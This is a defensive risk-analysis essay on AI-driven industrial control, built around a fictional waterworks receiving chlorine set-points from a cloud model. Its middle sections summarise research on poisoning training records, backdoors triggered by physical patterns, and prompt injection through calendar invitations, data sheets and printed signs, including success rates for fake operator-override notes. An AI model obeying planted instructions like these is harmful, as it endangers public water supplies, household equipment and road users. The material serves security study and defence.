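The risk depends on what happens to the draft. If the assistant can load code into the PLC, it has the same power as an engineer's laptop and needs at least the same restrictions. Letting it only propose changes is safer, with an engineer reading each one, trying it on a simulated tank and loading it from a separate computer. Simulation would catch the lost trip quickly, because the pump would keep running when the simulated reading was 3.1 mg/L. It is less reliable against deliberate tampering, since malicious code can stay inactive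 until a date or signal that the test doesn't include. Reading every change line by line is slow, and for a large conversion it may use up much of the time the assistant saved.

Monitoring tools written with AI can make attacks harder to notice. The NSA and its partners advise owners to look for the public library that the attackers' scripts use on computers not approved for engineering work. An engineer who asks an AI assistant for a script to log PLC readings may get one that uses the same library. If this happens often, staff will come to see the library as routine and stop investigating it. Requiring approval for such scripts is inconvenient, but it keeps the library useful as a warning sign.

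### First-line defences

The FBI, CISA and the agencies behind AA26-097A tell owners to disconnect PLCs from the public internet. Exposure is common, and Unit 42's *Threat Brief* (2026) found exposed Rockwell equipment at roughly 5,600 internet addresses worldwide in April.

Finding the connection can be harder than removing it. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that most of the PLCs targeted in July were connected directly to a cellular modem. CISA warns that operators, vendors or contractors may have installed such modems without documenting them, and that routine scans can miss them even at well-run utilities. Checking mobile-data bills may be a better way to find them than checking the network diagram, but the owner also has to ask vendors, who may be paying the bills.

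Disconnecting equipment from the internet can make it harder to maintain. Some service companies depend on internet access for monitoring and repairs, as the agencies acknowledge in AA26-097A, and a small utility may have nobody who can drive to a pumping station at 3 a.m. The agencies recommend a secure gateway between the outside world and the plant. A remote engineer logs in to the gateway, which requires a second proof of identity, records the session and passes on only permitted traffic. This works even for an old PLC that can't check a second proof itself.

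The waterworks needs a connection to the cloud to receive its set-points, but its PLC doesn't need to be exposed to the internet. The gateway can make the outgoing connection, collect one number every 15 minutes and forward only that number to the PLC. It would not need to accept project files from the cloud. A plant whose AI only gives advice can send its data out through a one-way device, which the NSA and its partners recommend for data archives where appropriate. The waterworks couldn't use one as its only link, because it has to receive set-points as well as send data.

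A gateway also concentrates risk, because an intruder who takes it over may reach every controller behind it. It therefore needs prompt updates and someone who reads its logs. Gateways are often described as monitored when they only keep logs. At a small utility, an alert for any attempt to change a PLC's program is probably more useful than a full log that nobody reads, because legitimate changes are rare enough to check each one against a work order.

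Behind the gateway, the owner should limit who can reprogram the PLC. The agencies recommend replacing default passwords and accepting connections only from known engineering computers. At the waterworks, that could mean one laptop used only for programming the PLC, with no AI assistant installed. The PLC would reject program changes from the office network, the operator display and the gateway's path to the cloud.

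These measures would have made most of the reported 2026 attacks much harder, since the intruders depended on controllers reachable from the internet. The measures offer little protection against a dishonest engineer or an intruder who already controls the approved laptop. In those cases, the owner has to rely on protections at the PLC, such as a physical switch that blocks reprogramming, comparison of the running logic with a trusted copy, and a safety trip that the project file can't change.

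## Attacks on cloud decision services

The PLC's limit and the trip constrain the waterworks' cloud decision service, so an attacker who cares only about this plant would do better to start with the chlorine probe or the project file. An attacker who wants to harm many plants has good reason to choose the cloud, because a single provider may send set-points to hundreds of plants, some of which may have no working limit.

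### One decision, there and back

At 10:00 the PLC uploads readings showing that the tank is 70% full and the water contains 1.1 mg/L of chlorine. The cloud service stores them and passes them to its model, which applies the patterns it learned from old records and outputs 1.2 mg/L. The service returns that number to the PLC, which uses it until 10:15. An attacker can interfere with this exchange in six places.

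| Step | What an attacker can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded measurements | Falsify readings on their way to the cloud | Wrong decision |
| Stored and training data | Add or alter past records | Wrong decisions, possibly for months |
| Model and software supply | Corrupt the model or its code before the provider installs it | Wrong decisions for every customer |
| Accounts and interfaces | Use a stolen login to change settings or send commands | Wrong or forged decisions |
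| Returned command | Imitate or replace the set-point | Forged decision |
| Connection | Delay or block the traffic | Late decision or none |

Falsifying the upload does less damage than spoofing the sensor, because the PLC still has the true reading. If the tank contains 1.2 mg/L but the cloud receives 0.3, the model may return a setpoint of 2.0 mg/L, the highest the PLC accepts, and the PLC will hold the water at that level. A falsely high upload can be worse. If the cloud receives 2.5 mg/L, the model may return a setpoint of 0.5, which the PLC also accepts, and the trip does not protect against under-dosing.

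Uploading operating data to a cloud service also exposes it to theft. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can use centralised operating data to plan more precise damage. A model trained on short-lived readings may also retain traces of them long after the plant would have deleted the originals.

Poisoning means corrupting the records from which a model learns. For example, a simple model might output the average set-point that operators used in similar conditions. If an attacker adds 100 records of 2.0 mg/L to 10,000 honest records averaging 1.2 mg/L, the overall average rises only to 1.21 mg/L. But if only 20 of the honest records, also averaging 1.2 mg/L, come from nights when the tank was nearly empty, and all 100 of the attacker's records describe such nights, the average for those conditions rises to 1.87 mg/L. The model will perform normally in ordinary tests but choose too high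 a set-point on the nights when the plant has the least water in reserve.

Attacks on inputs show a similar weakness. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) studied world models, which predict how a scene will develop and can help train robots. The researchers altered a model's input images and inspected the results by hand. The model was most vulnerable in unfamiliar or uncertain settings, even where it handled unaltered images fairly well.

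Some services also store documents for a language model to consult. According to *SEAL* (2026), attackers can plant instructions in an AI agent's memory, its knowledge base or the descriptions of its tools. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) considers industrial documents, which companies now give to language models to produce other documents. A sentence hidden in a pump's data sheet could alter a maintenance plan, and an engineer might later copy a limit from that plan into the plant's settings. This attack is plausible, but *When the Spec Sheet Lies* found no earlier research directly on injection into such documents.

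The provider may also have bought its model, its software libraries or both from suppliers. A supplier, or someone who has broken into one, can add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project, TrojanRobot, which used a backdoor to make robots misbehave when a certain physical pattern came into view. At the waterworks, the trigger could be an unusual tank level that no acceptance test includes.

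CISA and its partners advise owners to ask vendors for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and to find out where the product's models run. The list is useful when a component is found to be unsafe. It can't reveal a backdoor, and neither can a digital signature on the model if the backdoor was added before signing.

An attacker with a stolen login needs no knowledge of machine learning. If every plant uses the same access key, an attacker can steal it from the worst-protected plant and use it against the others. If the service is an AI agent, attackers can do without a login. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that an injected instruction can change which tool an agent calls and what values it supplies, so the attacker acts with the agent's permissions. CISA and its partners recommend logging AI actions under an identity separate from those of people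 and ordinary machines, which would at least show investigators where a command came from.

Forging one command may have little effect. *PLCBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can turn access to a PLC into lasting physical effects, notes that a valid write may be irrelevant to the process, too brief to matter or soon overwritten. Suppose the chlorine level in the water is 1.2 mg/L at 10:00, when an attacker forges a set-point of 2.0 mg/L. The pump can raise the level by at most 0.05 mg/L a minute, so it reaches at most 1.95 mg/L before the next genuine set-point arrives at 10:15. To keep the water at 2.0 mg/L, the attacker has to forge every later command or block the genuine ones.

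### Wrong, forged, late and missing decisions

These four failures need different defences. A wrong decision is a bad value sent by the real service through the proper channel, while a forged decision comes from someone else. Authenticating the sender catches decisions forged on the network, but it doesn't catch wrong decisions, or commands from an intruder using the service's own account.

A decision can be sound when the service makes it but out of date when it arrives. How much the delay matters depends on the process. A chlorine set-point that arrives ten minutes late hardly affects a large tank, but a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 30 m during a two-second delay. CISA and its partners note that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of some operational technology, and that this matters more when the AI takes part in control.

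If no decision arrives, the outcome depends on what the equipment does by itself. The PLC could keep the last set-point, return to a fixed value or stop dosing. Somebody has to choose among these before the connection fails, because keeping the last set-point is safe only if that set-point was safe. CISA and its partners advise owners to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual operation.

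An attacker can send one forged set-point of 0.5 mg/L and then cut the connection. If the PLC keeps the last value it received, the water stays under-dosed until somebody notices. Analysts who rate forgery as brief and disconnection as harmless will miss this combined attack.

### Why one service can affect a whole fleet

If 200 waterworks each have an independent 1% chance per year of an intruder taking over their set-points, two plants a year suffer a takeover on average. If all 200 instead use one cloud service that has a 1% chance per year of being taken over, the average is still two plants a year, but all 200 receive false set-points together, in one year out of 100 on average. A plant in trouble can usually borrow staff, spare parts or tankers of water from its neighbours, but when the shared service is attacked, the neighbours need those resources themselves.

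The average also does not reflect differences in the attacker's effort. CyberAv3ngers had to reach exposed PLCs at many sites, whereas an intruder at a cloud provider can send a false value to every customer at once. An accidental error in a model update can spread just as fast. A repair can too, which is one of the better arguments for a shared service.

Customers can also affect one another when a service processes their data together. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested this with simulated household robots. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, received every robot's observations in one request and returned an action for each. The researchers added hostile text to the instructions or to one robot's observations. Their goals included making the robots break a mug and an egg, and making them put a knife in a microwave.

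Text aimed at one robot also changed what its teammates did. Giving each robot its own request to the model made the attacks less successful but did not stop them. The researchers ran each attack condition only five times. They also used no safety filters and inserted the text directly instead of making the robots read it from a sign, so real attacks would probably succeed less often. The route between robots is still worth taking seriously, because a provider that put several plants' notes into one language-model request to save money would open a similar route between plants.

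Vehicles in a fleet can also stop together, which causes a different problem for other road users than the same number of breakdowns spread over a year. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and later said nobody was hurt (Caixin Global, 2026). Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 vehicles were affected and that police blamed a "system failure", with the cause still under investigation the next day. Neither article establishes whether a remote service had failed.

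### Text and images that steer devices

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same form, as text or images, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker writes to the model, and in indirect injection, the attacker leaves instructions in something the model will read later, such as an email or a sign. The waterworks' system would become vulnerable to prompt injection if the provider replaced its current model with a language model that also read operators' notes.

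*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes the best-known demonstration on a commercial product, an attack on Google's Gemini assistants, which can read a user's calendar and control smart-home equipment. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The assistant read the title when the user asked about upcoming meetings. After the user gave an ordinary reply, such as a thank-you, it opened the windows, started the boiler or switched on the lights.

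Google had already tried to prevent one agent from starting another. Only a central coordinating model could start an agent, and each agent kept its working material private. But the coordinator read the calendar agent's output, which included the attacker's hidden instructions, so isolating the agents did not help much.

Nassi and colleagues described 14 attacks, three of them on home equipment, and ran their experiments on their own accounts. They did not count failed attempts, so their results prove that the attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed. After they reported the attacks in February 2025, Google added user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that looks for injected instructions. Google says it tested these fixes extensively and deployed them before the researchers published.

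The researchers also estimated how much their own set of defences would help. They scored six factors, including the attacker's equipment and expertise, from 0 to 3. With the defences in place, the average was 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which their scale moves from "unlikely" to "moderately likely". If better AI tools made the attack easier by one point on any factor, the average would rise to 1.33, and the risk from opened windows would go from medium back to high on their scale.

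Printed signs can have a similar effect on vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for wordings and colours that would steer such a model. Their attacker knew the model's task and could test signs on the model beforehand, but had no access to its inner workings. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows give results for pictures not used to design the signs.

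| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a crowded roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone mistakes a decoy for the police car it is seeking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving model gives the attacker's command | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Small robot car proceeds towards an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
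| Same robot car, sign at the side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The GPT-4o results are convincing. The InternVL driving result is much weaker evidence, because its margins of error are wide and the model already gave the dangerous answer a third of the time with no sign present. For the robot car, the researchers printed the signs and photographed them with the car's own camera under different lighting. In one case GPT-4o generated a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then output a command to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe. Prompting a model to reason about safety before it acts is therefore not a dependable defence.

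Samarakoon and colleagues tested simpler notes, without an automatic search. They put a paper note on a table where a robot arm was meant to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, and asked three models to plan the next move from photographs, though no robot moved. Across 20 different notes, the attack succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A note wishing the reader a nice day never caused the errors the attack aimed for.

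Those averages depend heavily on the choice of notes. Five of the 20 were generic labels, such as one naming a common drop zone, and they never worked. A note containing a fake operator override worked about 80% of the time across the three models. A real attacker would use the most effective note, so the threat model should use that note's success rate rather than the average.

Their analysis also separates two reasons why a model resists. A successful attack almost always requires the model to mention the note in its reasoning and then comply with it, so

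success rate ≈ P(mentions the note) × P(complies, given that it mentions it).

GPT-4o noticed the notes 35.1% of the time and complied 76.7% of the time when it did, so it both noticed and complied in 27% of cases. Qwen noticed them less often (24.2%) and was far less likely to comply when it did (20.7%), for a combined rate of 5%. A model's resistance to notes it has noticed is more valuable than a tendency to overlook them, because a model that only overlooks them may become easier to attack as its vision improves.

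Samarakoon and colleagues then tried three defences, with these success rates for the attacker.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% | |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | Depends on the model's obedience |
| Ask the model again whether the plan fits the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% | Extra delay and cost; the checker sees the same note |
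| Cover all text before the model sees the picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | The robot can't read labels |

Covering text worked every time but would be useless for a robot that has to tell a drum of chlorine solution from a drum of acid. The experiments also did not include attackers who knew about the defences and adapted to them. The models tested are well behind current ones, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Owners should ask vendors for results on the model they are buying, including the success rate of the best attack as well as the average.

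### When the remote decision comes late

The clearest case of dependence on remote decisions was a power cut, with no attack involved. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, as Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go.

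Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a burst of confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's product director told city supervisors that the cars had few problems at first, but that the trouble grew as the power cut lasted into the evening.

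A queue like this can form quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each handle two requests a minute, so together they handle 40. If 60 requests a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 15 minutes. The same staff would have coped easily with 39 requests a minute. (These figures are invented. Waymo has not disclosed how many cars stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).)

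The delays also affected people trying to clear the streets. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo blamed the same surge for slow answers on the hotline. Some robotaxis also blocked others. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately.

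Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right, and it explains why testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem. Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. A disaster can both increase the need for remote help and make that help harder to reach.

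An attacker could try to cause the same overload deliberately by creating many situations in which machines request help. In San Francisco, people handled the requests, but a queue would also form if a cloud model had too little computing power. Waymo's remedy was to send its whole fleet more information about power cuts so that the cars could proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also means fewer human checks when junctions are most confusing.

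### Choosing an architecture

CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI service has no persistent access to the plant's network. The waterworks' gateway can follow this design because it opens the connection itself to collect each set-point. However, a wrong decision can still reach the plant, and the provider can no longer log in to fix a fault.

One-way transfer is stricter because the hardware physically prevents anything from coming back. The sender can't receive the acknowledgements that computers normally use to detect lost messages, so it may have to transmit everything more than once. If such a device were the waterworks' only link, a person would have to read each recommended set-point elsewhere and type it in.

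Running the model on site removes the daily dependence on the connection and keeps the readings there. CISA and its partners suggest asking vendors whether their products can work this way. But the owner then has to buy, secure and repair the computer that runs the model, and a small utility that struggles to maintain a gateway will struggle with this too. The fleet problem also remains, because the provider may still send the same model update to everybody. With an on-site model, though, the owner can delay an update for a fortnight to see how it works at other plants, unless it contains an urgent security fix.

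Narrow permissions are cheaper and help with every design. The cloud service's account at the waterworks should only be able to supply one chlorine set-point, and each plant should have a separate key. In a home, the part of an assistant that reads invitations from strangers doesn't need permission to open windows. Such limits inconvenience users, who buy these assistants because they connect one thing to another. Nassi and colleagues advise users to restrict permissions but argue that vendors shouldn't depend on them to do so, because most users are not security experts.

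Contracts have to cover the parts of a cloud service that the owner can't control. Under the usual shared responsibility model, the provider secures its computers and software, and the owner secures its own accounts, data and settings. An AI service adds tasks that may be assigned to neither, such as checking training data or deciding when a model has become unreliable. CISA and its partners want contracts to assign AI security duties explicitly, including access control, incident response and audits. They also want vendors to disclose signs that an AI can give improper advice, and to let owners switch AI features off.

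The waterworks' contract should require the provider to give notice before it changes the model, keep the previous version ready, report a break-in within hours and name a contact who can be reached at any hour. The owner should also know which country's laws apply to the provider and whether it may train on the plant's data. A small utility may not have the bargaining power to get all these terms. Even a generous contract only pays for damage afterwards, so the owner still needs protection at the plant for the hours before the provider admits that something is wrong.

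### Advice or direct control

In advisory use, the model recommends an action and a person carries it out. In direct control, the recommendation goes straight to the equipment, as at the waterworks. CISA and its partners advise limiting direct control without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. Google has taken a step in the same direction by adding confirmations for sensitive actions in Gemini.

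A person can catch a wrong or forged decision if it looks odd and there is independent evidence to compare it with. An operator who sees a request for 2.0 mg/L of chlorine when 1.2 has always been enough may call the provider. But if the chlorine probe is reading low, the operator and the model receive the same false reading, and the operator will probably approve the request. Human approval helps most when the person can check evidence that the model did not receive, such as a hand sample.

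Approval also takes time. If a set-point arrives every 15 minutes, an operator has 96 to approve each day, which takes more than three hours at two minutes each. Nearly all of them would be fine, so the operator would soon stop checking them closely. In San Francisco, too few people were available, and asking them for confirmation caused the delay.

The owner can avoid part of this trade-off by requesting fewer decisions. CISA and its partners advise checking whether an established technology would do the job before adopting AI. The PLC can hold a set-point without the cloud, so if the water changes slowly, one recommendation a day might give most of the benefit, with the morning operator checking it against a hand sample. A daily recommendation would come too late for a sudden change in the incoming water, so a plant on a river that turns muddy within an hour of heavy rain may have good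 reason to keep the faster loop.

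## Ranking scenarios and identifying high-risk components

The waterworks has three minimal cut sets, and its owner may have the money to deal with only one this year. The owner could use past bursts to decide which water main to replace, but past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Few plants have been attacked, victims often keep quiet, and attackers adapt, so a plant that has gone ten years without an attack could suffer one soon after somebody publishes a new method. Analysts therefore rank attacks by what they can judge without knowing how often attacks happen, mainly how hard an attack would be and how much harm it would do.

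### Scoring how hard an attack is

ISO/SAE 21434, the international cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, describes a procedure that other industries can use. Analysts rate the impact of an attack as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They rate its feasibility as very low, low, medium or high, and then look up a risk value from 1 to 5 in a matrix. When several routes lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the feasibility rating of the easiest one. It doesn't prescribe a method for rating feasibility, but an annex gives three examples, which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) compares.

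The most detailed method adds up points for five kinds of effort.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, including finding the weakness and developing the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
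| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several items made to order 9 |

More points mean a harder attack. Attacks that total up to 13 points are rated high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The other two methods are quicker but treat physical attacks badly. One considers only where the attacker has to be, so an attack over a network rates high and one that needs physical access rates very low. The other multiplies four numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for software flaws. With physical access, even the values most favourable to the attacker give

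8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91,

and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. As Breier and Hou point out, an unlocked service port and a well-protected security chip therefore get the same rating. At the waterworks, the location method would rate a false cloud set-point high and interference at the chlorine probe very low. That is the wrong way round for an owner worried about water above 4.0 mg/L.

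The point method can tell these cases apart, but its results depend heavily on which attacker the analyst assumes. Breier and Hou scored an electromagnetic pulse that makes a car's computer skip a check on its start-up or update software. With an identical computer in each case, the attack scores 27 (very low feasibility) for the first person to develop it and 11 (high) for someone who follows the published procedure on a spare unit. For the person following the procedure, the score rises to 15 (medium) with a workshop's access to the car and 21 (low) with only brief, unauthorised access.

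Breier and Hou score an attack by how hard it is for someone copying an existing method, unless evidence shows that each attacker has to repeat the research. They also assume a component has no resistance to attack until someone has documented or tested that resistance. Both rules are sensible for equipment that stays in service for decades, since a method that takes months to invent may take a week to copy.

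### Three waterworks scenarios

The scores below are judgements about a fictional plant. The false reading comes from interference at the probe, and the cloud scenario includes defeating the PLC's limit and the trip, so all three scenarios end in the same loss.

| Factor | False chlorine reading | Altered project file | False cloud set-point, limit and trip defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
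| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Confidential: 7 |
| Opportunity | Difficult: 10 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | **17** | **36** |
| Feasibility | Low | Medium | Very low |
| Risk value | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Interfering with the probe scores 10 points for opportunity because the attacker has to stay near it unnoticed for most of an hour. Someone altering the project file needs to understand the plant's program but can use the manufacturer's ordinary software. The risk values come from the standard's example matrix, which *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. For a severe loss, the risk value rises from 2 when feasibility is very low to 5 when it is high.

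The altered file ranks first if preparing it would take up to a month. If a colleague estimates up to six months instead, that one step adds 13 points, more than the whole difference between a layman and a team of experts. Its total rises to 30, its risk value drops to 2, and the false reading ranks first.

The result also depends on which table the analyst uses, so two analysts who agree on every fact about the plant could still choose different priorities. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives a scale from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating IT security, on which six months scores 10 points instead of 17. With the other scores unchanged, the altered file would total 23 and stay one point easier than the false reading, in the same feasibility band.

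Better evidence can settle the ranking when more arithmetic can't. In the 2026 campaign, intruders altered project files using manufacturers' own software, so the owner should score an attacker who copies that method. If that attacker is proficient and prepares for a week, the total is 1 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 11, giving high feasibility and a risk value of 5. Even if better access controls make the opportunity difficult, the total is 17 and the file still ranks above the probe. The evidence for the probe's score is weaker because the published interference experiments tested other sensors. If an attacker could hide a small transmitter and leave, the probe's total would fall from 24 to 18, raising its risk value to 4.

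The cloud scenario's last place needs no points at all. Breier and Hou say that one attack path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and requires no more of any of the five factors. Suppose that the limit and the trip can be defeated only by writing to the PLC. An attacker who can do that could raise the dose there directly, so breaking into the cloud provider as well is wasted effort. The altered file dominates on any table that gives more points for more effort. (This holds for one plant, not for an attacker who wants to harm all the provider's customers.)

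A false set-point by itself is much easier. With a stolen login, it might score 8 (high feasibility), but the water would reach only 2.0 mg/L. For the loss in the example, the impact is negligible and the risk value is 1. An analyst who combines the ease of stealing a login with the severity of poisoned water will get 5 instead. This mistake is easy to make when different people score feasibility and impact, so both need to score the same complete path.

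### Zones and security levels

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, ranks parts of the plant instead of individual attacks. The owner divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, the connections between them. The owner then gives each zone a target security level based on the attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means. Level 3 covers sophisticated attacks by people who know industrial systems, and level 4 covers similar attacks by people with extensive resources and strong motivation.

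An owner can set these levels without estimating a probability and can write them into a purchase contract. Dividing the system into zones also prompts the owner to consider what else an intruder could reach from a compromised device. Finding suitable products may be harder. Vakhnovskyi recommends level 2 as the minimum for indoor farms but found that none of the ten control-system vendors in that market held an IEC 62443 certificate.

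Vakhnovskyi assigns levels 1 to 2 to sensors and actuators, 2 to 3 to local controllers, and 3 to 4 to the cloud. Applied to the waterworks, this pattern would protect the cloud service most and the chlorine probe least, although the probe can cause the loss on its own and the cloud service can't. The standard doesn't require this pattern, so the owner could put the probe, the PLC and the trip in one zone at level 3. But most of the levels' requirements concern logins, software and data flows, so a probe that met them all might still pick up radio interference.

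### Ranking by consequence

In Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, a method from Idaho National Laboratory, engineers first list the events that the organisation could not tolerate. They assume that a capable attacker will get into the network, and work out what the attacker would have to do to cause each event. They then look for changes to the plant that would prevent the event or make it much less severe.

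This approach suits physical plants because consequences change more slowly than attack tools. AI-written scripts can reduce the expertise needed for an attack within months, but the harm from 4.0 mg/L of chlorine stays the same. The approach also keeps low scores on other factors from offsetting a severe loss. DREAD, the scoring scheme that Vakhnovskyi used, adds scores of up to 10 each for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Damage can therefore supply at most a fifth of the possible points, which may be why a stolen login outscored a gas hazard to workers.

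The three waterworks scenarios all end in the same loss, so severity alone can't rank them. Ranking by severity alone can also lead an owner to neglect moderate harms that happen often, such as lockouts that force staff to run pumps by hand. A workable compromise is to rank by severity, then by how many separate steps the attacker must complete, and to use feasibility points only to break ties. The altered file and the false reading then tie for first place because each requires only one step, and the evidence from 2026 breaks the tie in favour of the file.

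### The case against risk matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox began the main dispute over risk matrices with *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example in which one fuel leak loses an ounce five times an hour and another loses 10 pounds once a week. A US military matrix would arguably treat both as frequent, and it rates the first medium, because each spill is negligible, and the second high. But the first leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much as the second.

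Krisper also repeats Cox's warning that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when likely events tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose a two-by-two matrix splits yearly probability at 50% and cost at £500,000. A risk is low if both values are below these thresholds and medium if only one is above. An event with a 40% chance of costing £350,000 is low, with an expected cost of £140,000. An event with a 70% chance of costing £50,000 is medium, with an expected cost of £35,000. If probability plus cost in millions of pounds equals 0.75 for every event on the owner's list, as it does for these two, every medium risk has a lower expected cost than every low one.

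Krisper's objection to adding ranks applies to the feasibility table too. An ordinal scale puts levels in order but doesn't measure the distance between them. The definitions place "expert" above "proficient", but they don't justify a gap of exactly three points, or treating those points as equivalent to the three for restricted knowledge. The matrix then discards detail. In the ISO/SAE 21434 matrix, a severe loss with low feasibility and a moderate loss with high feasibility both score 3.

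Changing the method can also change the score. In the standard's example, a Bluetooth attack that switches off a car's headlamps at night scores 4. Marques and colleagues scored the same attack 3, using ratings from a public catalogue of attack patterns. They attribute the difference to how they calculate feasibility and suggest that 3 may be more realistic. Judging by their matrix, though, the difference seems to come from the severity rating. The catalogue rates the attack's typical severity as high, and a rating of "very high" would have produced a 4 with the same feasibility. That typical severity doesn't account for the danger to a driver heading towards a tree in the dark. Their feasibility formula has a worse problem, because it adds points for the skill an attack requires and so rates harder attacks as more feasible.

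Defenders of matrices, including the risk consultant Julian Talbot, value them because they are convenient and widely understood. A stronger argument for using them to rank attacks is that an owner has no figure for how often chlorine probes are attacked, whereas Cox's fuel example works because anyone can measure how often a tank leaks. An expected loss calculated from an invented frequency is no more accurate than a coloured square in a matrix, and it may look more authoritative.

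Krisper instead proposes estimating ranges and carrying them through the calculation. Suppose the owner puts the chance of an altered project file next year at 0.5% to 5%, and of a sufficiently false reading at 0.1% to 2%. The ranges overlap, so the owner shouldn't claim to know which is more likely. For the cloud scenario, suppose the chance of a break-in at the provider is 1% to 5%, the chance that the intruder also defeats the limit is 1% to 10%, and the chance that the trip then fails too is 5% to 50%. Multiplying the three low ends together, and then the three high ends, gives a range of 0.0005% to 0.25%, which is entirely below the range for the altered file. These inputs are guesses, but using ranges shows which comparisons they can support.

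Huang and colleagues' ASTRAL tool automates a similar calculation. It turns attack paths into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each depends on the events before it. They demonstrate it on FrostyGoop, malware that cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Ukraine for two days. They acknowledge that the risk estimates depend on the quality of the drawings supplied, so a plant with poor drawings should treat the estimates with caution.

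A small utility can use a risk matrix to separate obviously serious scenarios from trivial ones and to explain the result to its board, but it shouldn't use one to rank scenarios that fall in neighbouring squares. Krisper would abandon matrices altogether, which goes too far for a utility of this size.

### A test for high-risk components

Owners usually budget by component, so they also need to know which components matter most. A component is high-risk if its compromise leads to a severe loss, either alone or together with one other failure that would not cause the loss by itself. Without that last condition, every component would qualify, because any of them could be paired with a failure that causes the loss on its own, such as a badly wrong chlorine sensor.

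| Component | Loss if compromised alone? | Loss with one other failure? | AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine sensor | Yes, if it reads more than 2.8 mg/L too low | Not needed | No |
| PLC and project file | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Engineer's laptop | Yes, by loading an altered file | Not needed | No |
| Dosing pump | Yes, if it ignores commands to stop | Not needed | No |
| Safety trip | No | Yes, with a fault in the dosing program | No |
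| Cloud decision service | No | Yes, with a sensor reading 2.0 to 2.8 mg/L too low | Yes |

The pump is a new entry because the attack tree doesn't include the possibility that it fails to respond to commands. If the pump keeps running after the PLC sends a stop command, the trip fails too, because it works by stopping the pump.

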